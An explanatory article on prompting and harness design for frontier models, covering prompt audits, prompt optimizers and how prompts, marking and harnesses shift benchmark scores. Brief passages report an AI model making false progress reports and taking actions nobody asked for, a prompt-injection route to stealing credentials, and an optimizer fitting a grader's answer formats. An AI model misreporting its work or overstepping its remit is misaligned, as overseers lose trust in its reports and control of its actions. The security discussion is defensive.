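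The rules were meant to prevent errors, but on gpt-5 they led to three, all of which Khan attributes to reading too strictly. One problem describes a phone as "two times older" than a phone that is one year old. The expected answer is two years old, but with the rules gpt-5 answered three. In another problem, a girl sells 15 cups of lemonade at $2 each and 20 more the next day "at the same price". The model didn't give a total because "price" might mean the whole first day's takings.

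The explanation is plausible, but the cases don't support it very well. One of gpt-4o's supposed errors was on the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, where each term is meant to be the previous term plus its own position in the sequence. The model answered 17, which fits the numbers because the gaps grow by one each time. Khan's answer of 18 follows the stated rule, but that rule would make the second term 4, not 3. In another of his examples of the rules' advantage, both prompts led to the right answer. He also classified only the three gpt-5 errors from the sample, not the 79 from the full benchmark, where the rules' disadvantage is clearest.

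### What happened when developers cut their prompts

Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. Some of the removed text repeated the tool descriptions, because older models sometimes needed to read an instruction twice. Anthropic also dropped examples of how to use tools, because it found that they limited its newest models to a narrow range of approaches. A to-do tool now has a status field whose option names, "pending", "in_progress" and "completed", indicate how to use it.

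Anthropic moved its detailed guidance on code review and verification into skills that Claude Code loads only when needed. The full definitions of some tools also stay out of the context until the model searches for them. The 80% cut therefore doesn't mean that the agent can do its job with a fifth of the guidance.

*Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, a newsletter article from Product Compass, provides some outside evidence about the size of the cut. It describes a capture of the prompt that Claude Code sends. On Opus 4.8, the prompt had shrunk from 2,686 words to 830 with the memory feature on (a cut of about 69%) and to 514 with it off (about 81%). This roughly confirms that Anthropic shortened the prompt, but not that the cut was harmless. The only evidence Anthropic offers of harmlessness is its statement that its coding evaluations showed "no measurable loss". It doesn't give the scores, the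 number of tasks or any indication of how small a loss the evaluations could have detected.

OpenAI reports that in a sample of its internal coding-agent tests with GPT-5.6, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% while cutting token use by 41–66% and costs by 33–67%. The increase in scores implies that the removed text was harming performance, not just redundant.

However, OpenAI doesn't name the tests or give the number of runs, the starting scores or the prompts. It's also unclear whether 10% means ten percentage points, which would raise a score of 60% to 70%, or a relative increase, which would raise it to 66%. OpenAI calls the ranges "directional" and tells developers to check them on their own tasks.

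Earlier models needed help staying on track, so developers spelled out the process in lines like "First inspect A, then inspect B, then compare every field". OpenAI had already warned that with GPT-5.5 such instructions can add noise, narrow the model's search for a solution and make its answers mechanical. It prefers a goal, such as "Resolve the customer's issue end to end", followed by a list of what counts as success. Anthropic similarly warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its work.

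In notes on remarks by the Claude Code team, the software developer Simon Willison reports that lists of prohibitions ("don't do X and don't do Y") can also reduce the quality of the latest models' results. This claim also comes without figures.

### Harness parts that later models didn't need

Harnesses can go out of date too. Anthropic treats each component of a harness as an assumption about something the model can't do alone. One of its engineers tested several of these assumptions on a harness that builds whole applications from a short request. A planner agent turned the request into a full specification. A generator agent wrote the code one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. An evaluator agent clicked through the running application as a user would and sent faulty work back.

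With Opus 4.5, this harness cost over 20 times as much as a single agent. But when the engineer asked for a program for making video games, the single agent's program made a game that didn't respond to the controls, while the harness's program made a playable one.

After Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the sprints because the new model seemed able to keep a long job coherent without them. The engineer also had the evaluator check the work only once, at the end, and found it worth running only when the task was near the limit of what the generator could do alone. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features. Anyone following a general rule that better models need less scaffolding would have removed the planner too. These findings were the engineer's own judgements of finished applications,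 not scores on a fixed test.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with extra tools in their harnesses. This suggests that the tools had become unnecessary, but not that they would have held Fable 5 back.

A weakness can also return in a later model. Anthropic stopped clearing the context window for Opus 4.5 because that model no longer wrapped up long tasks early. But Fable 5 occasionally suggests starting a new session or trims its own work during very long sessions, most often when the harness shows a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide the countdown or tell the model that it has plenty of context left.

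Some parts of a harness need to become stricter as models improve. In an early design for its hosted agents, Anthropic ran the code that Claude wrote in the same container as the access credentials for other services. An attacker who slipped an instruction into Claude's input only had to get Claude to read the credentials. Anthropic could have limited what each credential allowed, but that would have assumed that Claude couldn't do much with a limited credential, and Claude was getting smarter. Anthropic instead moved the credentials to a place that Claude's code can't reach.

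### How to audit an old prompt

OpenAI recommends starting from a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerunning the same evaluations. When the Anthropic engineer instead began by cutting the harness back drastically, the results got worse, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered.

A careful audit would go like this:

1. Choose a set of realistic tasks and a way of marking them, and don't change either during the audit.
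2. Run the existing prompt more than once, to see how much the score varies by itself.
3. Remove one block of instructions and rerun the same tasks.
4. Put the block back only if the results got worse. Otherwise leave it out while testing the next one, because two blocks that repeat each other will both look useless as long as the other is there.
5. At the end, compare the final prompt with the original.

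The last comparison matters because small losses add up. If twenty deletions each lowered the score by half a point, the total loss would be ten points, but each drop would probably be too small to notice in its own rerun.

An audit can miss a loss of several percentage points. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 200 tasks. If the evaluator compares only the overall success rates with and without the instructions, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) = 0.04, or 4 points. At the usual 95% standard, a difference of less than about 8 points can't be distinguished from chance. If deleting the instructions lowered the success rate by 5 points, nearly four audits out of five would miss the loss, and the developer could honestly report "no measurable loss". Anthropic may have used many more tasks than this, but without the number, outsiders can't tell how small a loss it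 ruled out.

Comparing the results task by task is more sensitive. Suppose 12 tasks fail only with the shorter prompt and 2 fail only with the longer one. The loss is still 5 points, but chance would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time.

Neither comparison is much use for detecting rare disasters. If an agent without a certain rule would delete someone's files in one task out of a thousand, there is an 82% chance that this would not happen in a test of 200 tasks. By the audit's standard, the rule should then be deleted. This matters for Claude Code because Anthropic says it originally gave the model strong guidance of this kind to avoid worst cases like deleted files. A general coding score provides little information about those cases.

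A safeguard therefore needs its own tests before anyone deletes it. The tester can write tasks in which the dangerous action is a tempting shortcut and count how often the agent takes it with and without the safeguard. Anthropic used such tasks to study false progress reports by Fable 5. Telling the model to check each claim against its tools' output nearly eliminated the false reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them.

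An agent that passes 100 such tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 3% on similar tasks. When a single failure would do serious damage, it is safer for the harness to block the action, as Anthropic did with its credentials, than to rely on the instruction or the model's judgement.

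## Which prompting practices remain useful?

Some lines should stay in a prompt however often it is audited, such as those stating a shop's refund policy, a customer's taste in wallpaper or a manager's permission to spend £500. These details aren't general knowledge, so even a very capable model can't get them unless something in its context reveals them.

### What a missing rule costs

Suppose a model decides refund requests for a shop, and 30% of the decisions turn on a company rule that nobody put in the prompt. Perhaps the rule is about opened headphones, which some shops take back and others don't. If a guess about the rule is right half the time, even a model that makes no other mistakes has an expected accuracy of only

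0.70 + (0.30 × 0.5) = 0.85.

The 85% is an average over many shops. A model that always makes the same guess will get all the headphone cases right at one shop (100% overall) and all of them wrong at another (70%). A developer who happens to test it at the first shop will wrongly conclude that the prompt doesn't need the rule.

Supplying the missing rule helps a strong model more than a weak one, because the weak model would still get many of the headphone cases wrong. If a model gets a proportion *a* of decisions right when it knows all the rules, adding the missing rule raises its accuracy by 0.30 × (*a* − 0.5). A model that is right 60% of the time gains 3 points, one that is right 80% of the time gains 9, and a perfect one gains 15. Instructions that compensate for a weakness help weak models more than strong ones.

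Thariq Shihipar, who wrote Anthropic's *A Field Guide to Claude Fable*, describes something similar. With Fable, he felt for the first time that quality was limited by his own ability to clarify what the model didn't know. This is one employee's impression of his own company's product, but it is what one would expect from the arithmetic.

### Can the model infer the rule or ask for it?

A stronger model can sometimes guess better than a coin toss by relying on what is typical. If four shops in five take back opened headphones, a model that always guesses that a shop takes them back will be right 80% of the time and raise the average to 94%. But the guess is always wrong for the fifth shop, which would be better served by a coin toss. Shihipar warns that when instructions are too vague, Claude often follows industry best practices that may not fit the task.

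With access to the shop's records, the model could also work out the rule from past decisions. If it did this for half of the affected cases and guessed the rest with 50% accuracy, its average accuracy would be 92.5%. But past decisions only show what the staff did, and the shop may have changed its policy since then.

Users can also have the model ask them for missing information. Shihipar has Claude interview him one question at a time before it starts, and tells it to prioritize questions whose answers would change the design. For things he can recognize but not describe, such as a good layout, he asks for several very different mock-ups and reacts to them. Having the model ask questions only works if it notices that information is missing, and a model that assumes every shop takes back opened headphones has no reason to ask about them.

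None of this refutes the argument, because the information still has to reach the model's context somehow. But it does mean the developer doesn't have to write everything down in advance.

A model can discover a policy it hasn't read, because the policy already exists. Permission is different because someone has to give it. A model that correctly predicts that the manager would approve a £500 refund still doesn't have her approval.

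### What the guides still recommend

A current prompt for the shop might read:

> Settle the refund request below. The job is done when the customer has a decision and our records match it.
>
> We take back opened headphones because many of our customers receive them as gifts.
>
> You may refund up to £50 yourself. Prepare anything larger for the manager to approve.
>
> (The full refund policy and the customer's message go here, each between labelled tags.)
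>
> Give the decision first, then one sentence explaining it.

Anthropic and OpenAI still recommend everything in this prompt. It opens with the desired outcome and what counts as success. In OpenAI's customer-service example for GPT-5.5, success means the model bases its decision on the policy and account data, completes any allowed action before replying, and asks for "the smallest missing field" if evidence is missing.

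The remark about gifts gives the reason for the rule, which helps with cases the rule doesn't cover, such as an opened speaker. Anthropic suggests telling Fable 5 what larger task the request is part of, who it is for and what the result will let them do.

The £50 limit defines what the model is authorized to do. Fable 5 occasionally does things nobody asked for, such as drafting an email or making backup copies of code. Its successor, Fable 5.1, sometimes fixes nearby code or adds more tests than a change needs. Anthropic reports that instructing the model to mention such extras instead of doing them made them substantially less common "with no measurable change in task success", but gives no figures.

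The tags separate data from instructions. If the customer writes "The manager has already approved this", the tags show that the sentence came from the customer and not from the shop. A new employee would need to know that too. (The tags can't guarantee that the model will treat the claim with suspicion.)

Some advice about documents concerns the information a model needs, and some concerns how models process it. A shop, for example, will always have to give the model its policy or a way to find it. Anthropic also recommends placing long documents above the question and asking the model to quote the relevant passages before doing the task. The quotes help Claude ignore the rest of the document. This seems to compensate for a weakness, so a later model might not need the quotes.

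Anthropic recommends stating the desired format ("smoothly flowing prose paragraphs") rather than forbidding an unwanted one ("Do not use markdown"). It also still recommends giving Claude a role, which it says focuses the model's behavior and tone. The Wharton finding that expert personas rarely improve accuracy doesn't contradict this, because the researchers didn't measure behavior or tone.

Even real information can become unnecessary in a prompt once the model gets it another way. OpenAI tells developers to stop putting the current date in prompts for GPT-5.5, because the model already has the date in UTC. A shop in Sydney might still want to include its time zone, because its local date can differ from the UTC date.

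### When do examples help?

Anthropic's advice on examples seems inconsistent. In its general guide, Anthropic calls examples "one of the most reliable ways" to steer format, tone and structure. But the Claude Code team dropped its tool-use examples because they narrowed what the newest models tried.

Both claims could be true, because examples narrow what the model does. That helps the shop if it wants every reply in the same style. But if an agent is looking for the cause of an unfamiliar bug, three sample searches may keep it from trying a fourth kind that would have worked better. The general guide also warns developers to vary their examples so that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns.

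Anthropic's guide for Fable 5.1 has a good case of using an example to specify what a developer wants. When summarizing documents, this model is more likely than Fable 5 to copy passages without marking them as quotations. Anthropic recommends adding one complete example to the system prompt, with a user's request to compare two newspapers' reports on a closed bridge, a good response containing a single short marked quotation, and an explanation of why the response is correct. People disagree about how much paraphrase is enough, and the example shows how much this developer expects.

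An example can also specify something the user has trouble putting into words. Shihipar recommends that programmers who want a particular behavior point Fable at source code that already implements it, even if the code is in another programming language.

Separating format from exploration doesn't fully settle when to use examples. The general guide also claims that examples improve accuracy, and it recommends showing a problem, the method and the answer to influence how Claude reasons about similar problems. But it also recommends "think thoroughly" over a hand-written plan, on the grounds that Claude's reasoning is often better than what a person would prescribe. An example that shows the method also prescribes a plan, though less strictly. Anthropic publishes no measurements for either recommendation. A fair test would run the same model with and without examples on tasks with a house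 style and on tasks where the best method is unknown.

### Defaults that change direction

Instructions that adjust a default behavior can become more useful with a stronger model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra stays coherent over long tasks better than its predecessors, but is more likely to ask for clarification where they would have made an assumption. OpenAI therefore supplies new instructions that tell the model to "bias towards action", to treat "can you..." as a request to do the work, and to do all the work it already has authority for before asking a question, so that the user can approve something concrete.

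Default reply length has gone back and forth between models. GPT-5.6 was terse, while GPT-6 Astra tends towards detailed, heavily formatted replies. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise by default than earlier models and recommends that developers revisit "be concise" instructions when they switch to it. A developer who deleted that instruction for GPT-5.6 may have wanted it back for GPT-6 and then had to reconsider it for GPT-6.2.

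The companies also give opposite advice about delegation. Claude Opus 5 hands work to subagents more readily than earlier Opus models, so Anthropic offers wording to limit this. OpenAI offers wording to encourage delegation because GPT-6 Astra may delegate less than a developer wants.

Asking questions differs from writing style because asking too few brings back the missing-rule problem. Suppose the model guesses right half the time, a wrong decision costs the full amount, and interrupting the manager costs £5 of her time. Guessing on a £40 refund has an expected cost of £20, so the model should ask. For a £6 cable the expected cost is £3, less than the cost of interrupting her, so the model should guess. The right number of questions depends on what mistakes and interruptions cost the shop, so the model needs that information.

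Anthropic's instructions for making Fable 5.1 work alone open by telling the model that it is operating autonomously and that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions. Anthropic reports that this opening accounts for much of their effect. The opening gives the model information it couldn't have known, so the instructions work largely by specifying the situation, even though they look like an adjustment to the model's behavior. Anthropic also warns that they may make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests.

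Better software can ease the trade-off. OpenAI describes a tool that lets GPT-6.2 ask the user a question and keep working on anything that doesn't depend on the answer.

### From prompting trick to product feature

Developers used to control the format of a reply by writing its first few characters themselves, which is called prefilling. If their software needed JSON, a common data format, they could start the model's reply with an opening brace, and the model would usually continue in JSON. Anthropic stopped supporting prefilling starting with the Claude 4.6 models and Mythos Preview, and a request that ends with a prefilled reply now produces an error.

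For strict formats, Anthropic recommends structured outputs instead. The developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the fields and their permitted values, and the feature constrains the reply to fit it. The mail-sorting shop could define one field with three permitted values, "billing", "delivery" and "returns". OpenAI offers a feature of the same name and tells developers to move schemas from the prompt into that feature.

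The shop still has to name its three departments, but it no longer needs the trick for making the model follow the format. The schema doesn't ensure that the answer is right, since "delivery" fits it even when the message is about a gift card.

Developers also used prefilling to skip opening remarks like "Here is the summary", but a direct instruction now does that. Some used it to get around needless refusals, which Anthropic says is no longer necessary because Claude has become much better at judging when to refuse.

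Product settings have also replaced some instructions about reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly didn't stop it from thinking when its effort setting was medium or higher. Anthropic tells developers to lower the setting instead.

### Letting a program write the prompt

Automated prompt optimization hands the wording over to software. With DSPy, an open-source framework that began at Stanford, a developer defines the inputs and outputs of each step and a measure of success, and an optimizer searches for prompts that score well. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced an optimizer that learns from written accounts of what went wrong. Its name is short for Genetic-Pareto, and it works like this:

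1. The developer supplies a simple starting prompt, a set of tasks, a way to score responses and a limit on the number of runs. GEPA splits the tasks into one set for learning and another for choosing between prompts, and scores the starting prompt on the second set.
2. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a few of the learning tasks. It records the model's reasoning, any tool use, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message from a program.
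3. A language model reads this record, diagnoses the failures and writes a revised prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same few tasks. If the average score improves, the prompt joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole selection set. Otherwise GEPA discards it.
5. The cycle repeats until the runs are used up, and GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

The "Pareto" in GEPA's name refers to how it picks a prompt to revise. GEPA keeps every prompt that does best on at least one selection task, unless others make it redundant, and chooses among them in proportion to how many tasks each leads on. Suppose prompt A solves the first two of three tasks and prompt B solves only the third. GEPA would pick A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. A search that always revised the best overall prompt would never return to B, even though only B solves the third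 task. In some rounds, GEPA combines two prompts instead of revising one.

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA with two small models, Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini, on tasks including maths, following instructions and searching for facts across several documents. GEPA improved results by 13% on average, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2, an earlier optimizer. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA also beat reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, by an average of 6% over six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer runs.

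One prompt that GEPA produced shows where such gains can come from. The task was to write the second search query in a system that searches twice. The starting prompt only named the input and output fields. GEPA's version adds that the first search used the user's original question, so the second should look for what the first one missed. GEPA found this missing information about the system through trial and error.

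An optimizer may also learn which answer formats the grader accepts. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), the optimizer GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. A hand-written prompt gained 2 points, which wasn't statistically significant. But GEPA's prompt also told the model to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice answers the way the answer key did, so some of the extra points came from answers that had previously been marked wrong only because of their format. The result also comes from a single optimization run.

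Prompts that GEPA fits to one model don't reliably help another. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) reports results for several newer models with prompts that GEPA had optimized for other models. GPT-5.4-mini rose from 50% to 61% on algebra, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on both benchmarks with a hand-written chain-of-thought prompt. The scores are all multiples of 1/36, so the tests were probably small and the algebra gain may be only four problems. An optimized prompt seems to mix facts about the task, which any model could use, with corrections for one model's habits.

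Frontier models can also write prompts. Willison (2025) had a hunch that leading models had become competent at it, and Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) measured this in *RLPE*. They showed each prompt-writing model ten attempts at a task by a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b set to low reasoning effort. The attempts were marked right or wrong, and the prompt-writing model was asked for a better prompt. They also trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to write prompts, rewarding it according to how well gpt-oss-20b did with them. The table gives gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on puzzles (Enigmata), difficult reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) and block-stacking plans (PlanBench).

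| Who wrote the prompt | Enigmata | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (baseline prompt) | 34.8% | 15.3% | 5.2% |
| Qwen 9B, untrained | 40.3% | 19.7% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8% | 23.0% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4% | 22.2% | 58.1% |
| Qwen 9B, trained | 51.6% | 27.5% | 46.6% |

The frontier models wrote useful prompts, but the small trained model did better on two of the three benchmarks. It also beat GEPA on those two, even though GEPA used GPT-5.6 Sol to write its revisions.

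These figures don't show how much a frontier model would gain from an optimized prompt. Singhal and colleagues chose benchmarks because gpt-oss-20b improves a lot on them when it reasons more, and they ran it at low reasoning effort. A prompt that only got the model to reason more carefully would score well on these benchmarks, and a user might get the same benefit by raising the effort setting.

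All these methods need a set of tasks and a measure of success, and the optimizer supplies neither. If the refund shop ran GEPA on a hundred past decisions, it might well find the headphone rule and add it to the prompt. But if the clerks had been wrongly refusing those refunds, the optimized prompt would tell the model to refuse them too, and would score higher for doing so.

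## How far do test scores depend on the prompt and the software around the model?

A model's score depends on the model itself, the wording and layout of the prompt, how the evaluator extracts and marks the answer, and the harness (the software around the model). A better prompt can therefore raise the score without any change to the model. These influences are easy to confuse. For example, researchers once blamed layout for large swings in scores, but some of those swings now look like marking errors.

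### Changes in layout

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues tested changes that shouldn't affect a prompt's meaning. They varied the punctuation after words like "Answer", the capitalization, and the style of option labels, such as (A) or [A]. They ran open models such as LLaMA-2 on 53 tasks, putting each task in 10 randomly chosen formats and keeping the few-shot examples the same across formats.

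The spread, or the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst prompt formats, had a median of 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, but the researchers searched 320 formats for that model. Trying more formats tends to widen the spread, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many were tried.

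Layout could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, switching to a different format gave the other model a lead of at least two points about 14% of the time. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so giving every model the same format didn't make the comparison fair. Sclar and colleagues recommended reporting a range of scores across plausible formats.

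### Marking errors that look like sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that much of this sensitivity came from the marking. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the instructions for each, and compared two ways of marking. On multiple-choice questions, the older method takes the model's answer to be the option it gives the highest probability, and doesn't use a written reply. In the other method, Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the written reply and judges whether it matches the answer key.

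On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's score under the older method ranged from 25% (what guessing among four options would give) to 90%, depending on the instructions. When Gemini judged the answers, Gemma-2 averaged about 90%, and the standard deviation across the 12 versions of the instructions fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. Gemma-2 could answer the questions with any of the versions, but its scores under the older method often didn't reflect this.

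The ranking of the four open models also became more stable across versions of the instructions. The average rank correlation, which would be 1 if every version ranked the models identically, rose from 0.30 with the older method to 0.92 with the judge.

Sclar and colleagues also scored answers by their probabilities, so they might have found smaller spreads if a judge had read the replies instead. The later study can't show how much smaller, because Sclar and colleagues tested older models and used few-shot examples.

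Rigid marking doesn't explain everything. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the rank correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. People also checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of these questions, and the model was consistently right or consistently wrong across all 12 versions on only 52% of them. Hua and colleagues had turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words, so the rewording probably caused these changes. The changes largely cancel out in the average, so they matter less for comparing benchmark scores than for getting a reliable answer to a single hard question.

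Marking can be stable without a model as judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rule-based program could recognise mathematically equivalent expressions. Its rankings were as stable as the judge's, with a correlation of 0.96 for both.

### How often does the model have to be right?

Evaluators who ask each question many times must also decide how often the model has to answer correctly to pass it. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o each GPQA Diamond question 100 times, counted the questions it passed at three thresholds, and compared the results with the 25% expected from guessing.

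| Correct answers needed to pass | GPT-4o's lead over guessing | Gain from a format instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 5.1 points (not significant) | 8.6 points |
| 90 of 100 | 11.1 points | 5.6 points (not significant) |
| 51 of 100 | 21.7 points | 1.5 points (not significant) |

The same replies therefore support both the claim that GPT-4o does no better than chance and the claim that it clearly does better. However, the 25% baseline applies only to a guesser who picks one answer and repeats it 100 times. A guesser who guessed again each time would almost never get 51 right, let alone all 100. GPT-4o's score at the strict threshold shows that it was unreliable on many questions, but not that it was only guessing.

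The threshold also changes the verdict on a prompt. The format instruction told the model to reply "The correct answer is..." and made it right every time on more questions. It made little difference to the number of questions the model got right most of the time. A developer who can't tolerate errors should keep the instruction, while one who takes the majority answer from many attempts may not need it. (Some of the benefit could come from marking, because a program can more easily read a reply in a fixed format.)

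The threshold scores hide large differences on individual questions. "Please answer the following question" scored 61 points higher than "I order you to answer the following question" on one question and 63 points lower on another. With 100 attempts each, these gaps are far too large to be noise. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-4o showed no significant difference between the two prompts at any threshold.

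### Are frontier models less sensitive?

On some tests, the prompt barely affects frontier models' scores. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that they scored 97–99% on the American law school admission test with no special prompt, with an expert persona and with a restricted answer format. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, tests on 1,037 questions ruled out differences of more than two points. Scores this high had almost no room to rise but plenty of room to fall, and none of the prompts lowered them.

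A prompt that doesn't suit the model can still ruin a test result. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time on one yes-or-no task from LegalBench, a collection of legal tests, when given the benchmark's standard few-shot prompt. With a simpler prompt, it answered "yes" 45.5% of the time, close to the share of questions for which "yes" was correct, which was about half. An evaluator who used only the standard prompt might have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

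Typing errors are also still a problem. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. Of the word-level changes, such as typos or missing small words, the most damaging lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7. GPT-5 was using minimal reasoning, so its figures may overstate its sensitivity in normal use.

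Romanou and colleagues ran each test once and reported the worst change in each group. Single runs are noisy, so the worst change in a group will usually look worse than it really is.

More reasoning doesn't seem to stop changes in a prompt's text from lowering scores. Asking Opus 4.5 for chain-of-thought reasoning reduced its average drop under three kinds of word-level change only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 14.7 points with thinking turned on. This was the largest drop among the frontier configurations, although the samples were small.

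Typos, unlike layout changes, damage the information the model receives, and a garbled question would be harder for a person too. A test with typos measures something users care about. If a score changes when the answer labels change from (A) to [A], the difference mostly reflects a flaw in the test.

### What happens when the harness changes?

Changing the harness, the software around the model, can apparently affect a score more than switching to a new model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, 45.9% in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Papers present gains of two to four points as real advances, so readers could easily mistake a change of harness for a better model.

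But results also vary between identical runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Rerunning the same harness also altered 13%, while changing the model altered 26%.

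No harness led consistently, but a few combinations of model and harness stood out. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two by 8–9 points on a larger set of tasks. The likely cause was a limit on the length of each reply. Claude Code prompted the model to continue when it hit the limit, but OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended at the limit failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

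The harness sometimes had a much larger effect on cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable increase in tasks solved.

Other recent benchmarks also suggest that the model usually matters more than the harness:

- In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered information, the average effects of the harnesses ranged from −0.7 to +0.6 points, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points.
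- *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) combined results from many benchmarks and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects.
- *ShellBench* (2026) tested everyday tasks and found larger exceptions. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 53.2% in Claude Code, 8.2 points below its average across five harnesses.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A harness that withholds something the model relies on can have a much larger effect. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out. Scores compare the number of actions a model takes with the number people need.

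ARC Prize used two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own tools for managing context. For Astra, these tools preserve its private reasoning from one request to the next and compact the conversation when it gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
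|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large when both harnesses use maximum effort. Astra did far better on the Provider Adapter with no reasoning than on the Standard harness with maximum effort. At maximum effort, running Astra cost about $17,000 with the Provider Adapter and $26,000 with the Standard harness.

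On the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but Astra may have written more of its reasoning in the notes when it couldn't reason privately.

OpenAI had already tested this effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and used compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest moves.

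OpenAI recommends judging models with its own settings because they match how people use its products. ARC Prize wants to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the minimal interface. Astra scored 62.7% with the same restricted memory as its competitors and 99.9% with the memory features OpenAI built for it.

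Neither number is Astra's true score. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher one, but it is right that identical software can disadvantage some models. If a model is trained to keep its plans in private reasoning, its score will drop more when the harness discards that reasoning.

It is a mistake to compare a score from one harness with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

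### Why Pokémon needed less help

Claude Fable 5's success at Pokémon FireRed seems to be evidence against a strong dependence on the software around the model, because earlier Claude models had more help and still struggled. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 had no maps, navigation aids or data from inside the game.

The two results are consistent if the harnesses withheld different things. A stronger model can manage without a navigation aid because it can do that part of the task itself. But it loses more when its own reasoning is removed, as Astra's was on the Standard harness. In another game, Slay the Spire, Anthropic reports that a memory stored in files improved Fable 5's performance three times more than it improved Opus 4.8's.

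These are a company's claims about its own model, without full results. FireRed is also an old game with many published walkthroughs, which Fable 5 may have seen in training, while ARC-AGI-3's games were designed to be unfamiliar. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol also finished FireRed using only vision, yet the model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. So finishing one game does not reliably predict how a model will do on another in a different harness.

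### Finding a model's limits

The right amount of elicitation depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose model A scores 60% with a plain prompt and 75% after a week of tuning, while model B scores 65% and 80%. Model B scores higher in both cases, but A's developer can report a ten-point lead by tuning only A. A fair comparison gives both models the same conditions or the same tuning budget.

A test of maximum capability is meant to find out whether a model could do something at all, such as help someone break into a computer network. Unlike a success, a failure may be inconclusive, because the evaluator may have used a bad prompt and an attacker might spend months looking for a better one. The evaluator should therefore try hard to make the model succeed, with good tools and repeated attempts.

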